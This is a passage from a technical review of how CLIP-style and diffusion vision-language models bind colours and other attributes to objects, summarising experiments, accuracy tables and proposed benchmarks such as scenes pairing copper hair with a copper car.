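These experiments used only digits on a black grid, and Gurung and colleagues acknowledge that repeating them with real captions would take too many resources. But their account fits well with the linear map. If training seldom rewards a match between the two records of the binding, the encoders are unlikely to learn to produce one.

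### A rule that doesn't extend to new objects

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, who had earlier developed the matrix, later found a deeper fault in CLIP than a single-matrix repair would suggest. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) showed that CLIP's embedding of a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. Subtracting the vector for one object and adding the vector for another produced an embedding that behaved like that of the edited scene.

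A sum of objects preserves the binding only if each object's vector is more than the sum of its colour and its shape. Otherwise the two scenes come out the same:

(yellow + submarine) + (blue + bus) = (blue + submarine) + (yellow + bus)

CLIP's embeddings of single phrases are roughly sums of this kind, so the information about which attribute belongs to which object must be in the part of the embedding that the sums leave out. Sums of colour and shape vectors accounted for 71 percent of the variation in CLIP's image embeddings, and sums of whole-object vectors accounted for 84 percent. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted the colour and shape vectors, a classifier could no longer identify the separate colours and shapes, but it still identified the whole objects 85 percent of the time.

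The simplest addition that would preserve the binding is a product:

object = u(colour) + u(shape) + v(colour) ⊙ v(shape)

where ⊙ again multiplies matching entries. With one number per word, let v be 1 for yellow, −1 for blue, 1 for submarine and −1 for bus. The products for a yellow submarine and a blue bus add up to 1 + 1 = 2. For a blue submarine and a yellow bus they add up to −2.

CLIP doesn't seem to follow any rule this simple. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes made only of colour-shape combinations left out of training. Once training covered more than 30 percent of the combinations, the colours and shapes present could be identified from the predicted embeddings more than 80 percent of the time. For CLIP's image encoder, accuracy at identifying which objects were present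 never exceeded 20 percent. CLIP seems to have memorised a separate vector for each combination. If its image and text encoders memorise separately, their vectors for a combination absent from the training data needn't match.

Embeddings can represent which object has which attribute, although *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) gives a geometric argument that they can't. The argument assumes that an attribute makes the same small change to the embedding of either object, so the composite embedding is identical whichever object has which attribute. That premise fails if the embedding includes a product term, because yellow then changes a submarine's vector and a bus's vector differently. Uselis and colleagues trained CLIP-like models from scratch on lists of symbols standing for scenes, and these learned to bind combinations absent from their training data. With 400 possible objects, the models needed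 about half of them in training. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share included in training rose from 30 to 40 percent. Among about 500 such models, those that generalised best were also those whose embeddings were best predicted by a formula with products.

If CLIP's binding is largely memorised, a fix trained on some attribute-object pairs should work less well on others. In *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, Peng, Uselis and colleagues found this in all nine versions of CLIP they tested on synthetic scenes. Accuracy fell steadily as more of the pairs were new. They also compared ARO, a popular benchmark of photographs, with COCO, a collection of captioned photographs on which many of these methods train. About 80 percent of ARO's correct captions contain pairs that also occur in COCO, compared with 42 percent of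 its swapped captions. A model can therefore score well on ARO by relying on what objects are usually like and choosing the more familiar pair, without matching attributes to the objects in the photograph.

### Comparing whole images with whole captions

Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, blame the comparison itself, in which a single cosine has to settle every detail. They left the encoders alone and changed only the comparison:

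1. Cut the picture into many overlapping crops.
2. Split the caption into phrases, such as "black cat" and "white dog", and keep the full caption as well.
3. For each phrase, find the crop with the most similar embedding.
4. Average these similarities.

They tested this on pairs of generated scenes that differed only in a swap. A model had to match both pictures and both captions correctly, which random scores would achieve one time in six. The table gives the percentage of pairs that two models got right:

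| | Colour | Material | Size | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, whole picture | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.3 |
| CLIP, crops and phrases | 76.5 | 15.7 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Largest SigLIP 2, whole picture | 6.0 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Largest SigLIP 2, crops and phrases | 96.2 | 91.7 | 18.1 | 19.7 |

The whole-picture scores are below chance because one caption often scored higher than the other with both pictures, or one picture scored higher than the other with both captions. Either result is enough to fail.

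The improvement for colour is large, but it is weak evidence about whether the embeddings encode which attribute belongs to which object. The crops and phrases already separate the objects and their attributes, so a crop that shows only the cat reduces the task to single-object recognition, which a bag-of-words model can do. Size may have improved so little because a crop removes the other object, which makes it impossible to compare their sizes.

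In a more informative second experiment, Miranda and colleagues trained a small network on photographs to compare CLIP's embeddings of image patches with its embeddings of individual words. The network averaged 15.1 on the generated scenes, compared with 1.4 for CLIP. The same network scored 1.2 when it received only the embeddings of the whole picture and the whole caption.

That last number seems to contradict the result from Koishigarina and colleagues, whose matrix also worked on whole-picture vectors and chose the right caption about 95 percent of the time. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, since guessing would be right 50 percent of the time on their task. More of it probably comes from the training. They trained their matrix on synthetic scenes with swapped captions and tested it on more scenes of the same kind, whereas the network was trained on photographs and tested on synthetic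 scenes. If CLIP stores each combination in its own way, a correction that works for one collection of scenes may well fail on another.

Gurung and colleagues' models, trained on ideal data, compared whole pictures with whole captions by cosine similarity and still bound nearly every attribute to the right object. This also counts against the strongest version of Miranda and colleagues' view. Whole-picture comparison seems to make binding harder to learn from ordinary captions, without making it impossible.

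How much the whole-picture vector retains is also in dispute. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, define the share of the binding information in an embedding Z as

β = 1 − H(O | Z) / H(O)

O is the list of objects in the scene, such as "blue circle". H(O) is the uncertainty about that list before the embedding Z is known, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty left afterwards. β is 1 if the embedding completely determines the list. In the image networks tested, the single summary vector contained less than half of the information about the list, while the full set of patch vectors contained almost all of it.

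The classifier that was right 96 percent of the time, compared with less than half here, was working on scenes with only two objects. In Koishigarina and colleagues' tests, accuracy from image embeddings fell to around 60 percent in crowded scenes. So CLIP's image vector probably captures which attributes belong to which object well in simple scenes, but loses much of that information as the number of objects grows.

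### Diffusion models as classifiers

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion has to put each colour on the right object, at least when it works. It is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures with the help of a caption. To use it as a classifier, researchers add noise ε to a picture, ask the model to predict that noise under each candidate caption c, and choose the caption with the smallest average error:

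‖ε − predicted noise(noisy picture, c)‖²

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023) reported that Stable Diffusion could match colours to the right shapes in tests where CLIP did no better than chance. One suggested reason is cross-attention, which lets parts of the picture interact with individual words. This explanation is consistent with the argument against comparing the picture as a whole.

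Pearson and colleagues compared a diffusion classifier with CLIP and with ViLT, a model that processes the picture and the text together. The table gives accuracy on two-object pictures with five labels, before and after further training on some of the colour-shape pairs:

| Model | Seen pairs, before (%) | Seen pairs, after (%) | Unseen pairs, before (%) | Unseen pairs, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
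| CLIP | 22 | 75 | 34 | 23 |
| ViLT | 33 | 100 | 29 | 83 |
| Diffusion classifier | 35 | 52 | 39 | 73 |

Training improved CLIP on the seen pairs but made it worse on unseen ones, which is consistent with memorising combinations. ViLT and the diffusion classifier, which both let words interact with parts of the picture, generalised much better to unseen pairs. Oddly, the diffusion classifier did better on unseen pairs than on seen ones, and Pearson and colleagues take its low score on seen pairs as a sign that it doesn't bind attributes to objects consistently.

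A broader comparison was less favourable to diffusion classifiers. *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks. The diffusion classifiers were better than CLIP at spatial position, about equal on complex attribute tasks, and worse at counting. Scores also depended on the weight given to each noise level. On a test of binding with coloured shapes, Stable Diffusion 3 scored 63 percent with equal weights and 98 percent with weights tuned on a small part of the data. Since the model was the same, the lower score reflected the weighting more than the model's ability to bind.

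Models that process words and picture together can still match an attribute to the wrong object. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines cases where models that answer questions in text wrongly give an attribute of another visible object of the same kind. For example, a model asked about the colour of one bus may give the colour of the bus beside it. The noun is "bus" for both, so noun dependence can't explain the mistake.

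### Can coloured cubes test noun dependence?

Most of these experiments, like many tests of separate learning, use shapes whose red is always the same red. Uselis and colleagues define an object as a list with one value for colour and one for shape, so red is the same whatever the shape. This makes the test of binding clean, because no error can come from a wrong standard for "red", but it also means that a model with one fixed standard can get full marks.

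The product term records only that "red" and "cube" go together. It makes the vector for "red cube" differ from the sum of the vectors for "red" and "cube", which could be mistaken for a sign that the meaning of "red" depends on the noun. An embedding can depend on the particular pair of words even when the colour word means exactly the same thing for each noun.

*Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) tested 20 models from the CLIP and SigLIP families on generated pictures of everyday objects, using 250 kinds of object and 20 colours. All the models had trouble with binding, and more so in realistic scenes than against a white background. Many also chose wrong captions that repeated a colour or an object, though checking the full set of words should have been enough to reject them. The vocabulary left out people and animals, so the test didn't cover cases like red hair and white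 elephants. The pipeline also discarded pictures when a second model didn't name the colours as requested, which would tend to remove borderline shades.

A test of both abilities could show a person with copper hair beside a car of the same colour, with the captions "red hair and a brown car" and "brown hair and a red car". A system that applies one colour standard to every noun would have no basis for choosing, however well it matches colours to objects. Relying on typical colours would favour the second caption, because brown hair is more common than red hair and red cars are more common than brown ones. Only a system that accepts copper as red for hair but not for cars, and keeps track of which object is which, should prefer the first caption. Before the test could be used, people would have to agree that the first caption is better, and the Dutch speakers who judged copper hair and copper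 cars were far from unanimous.
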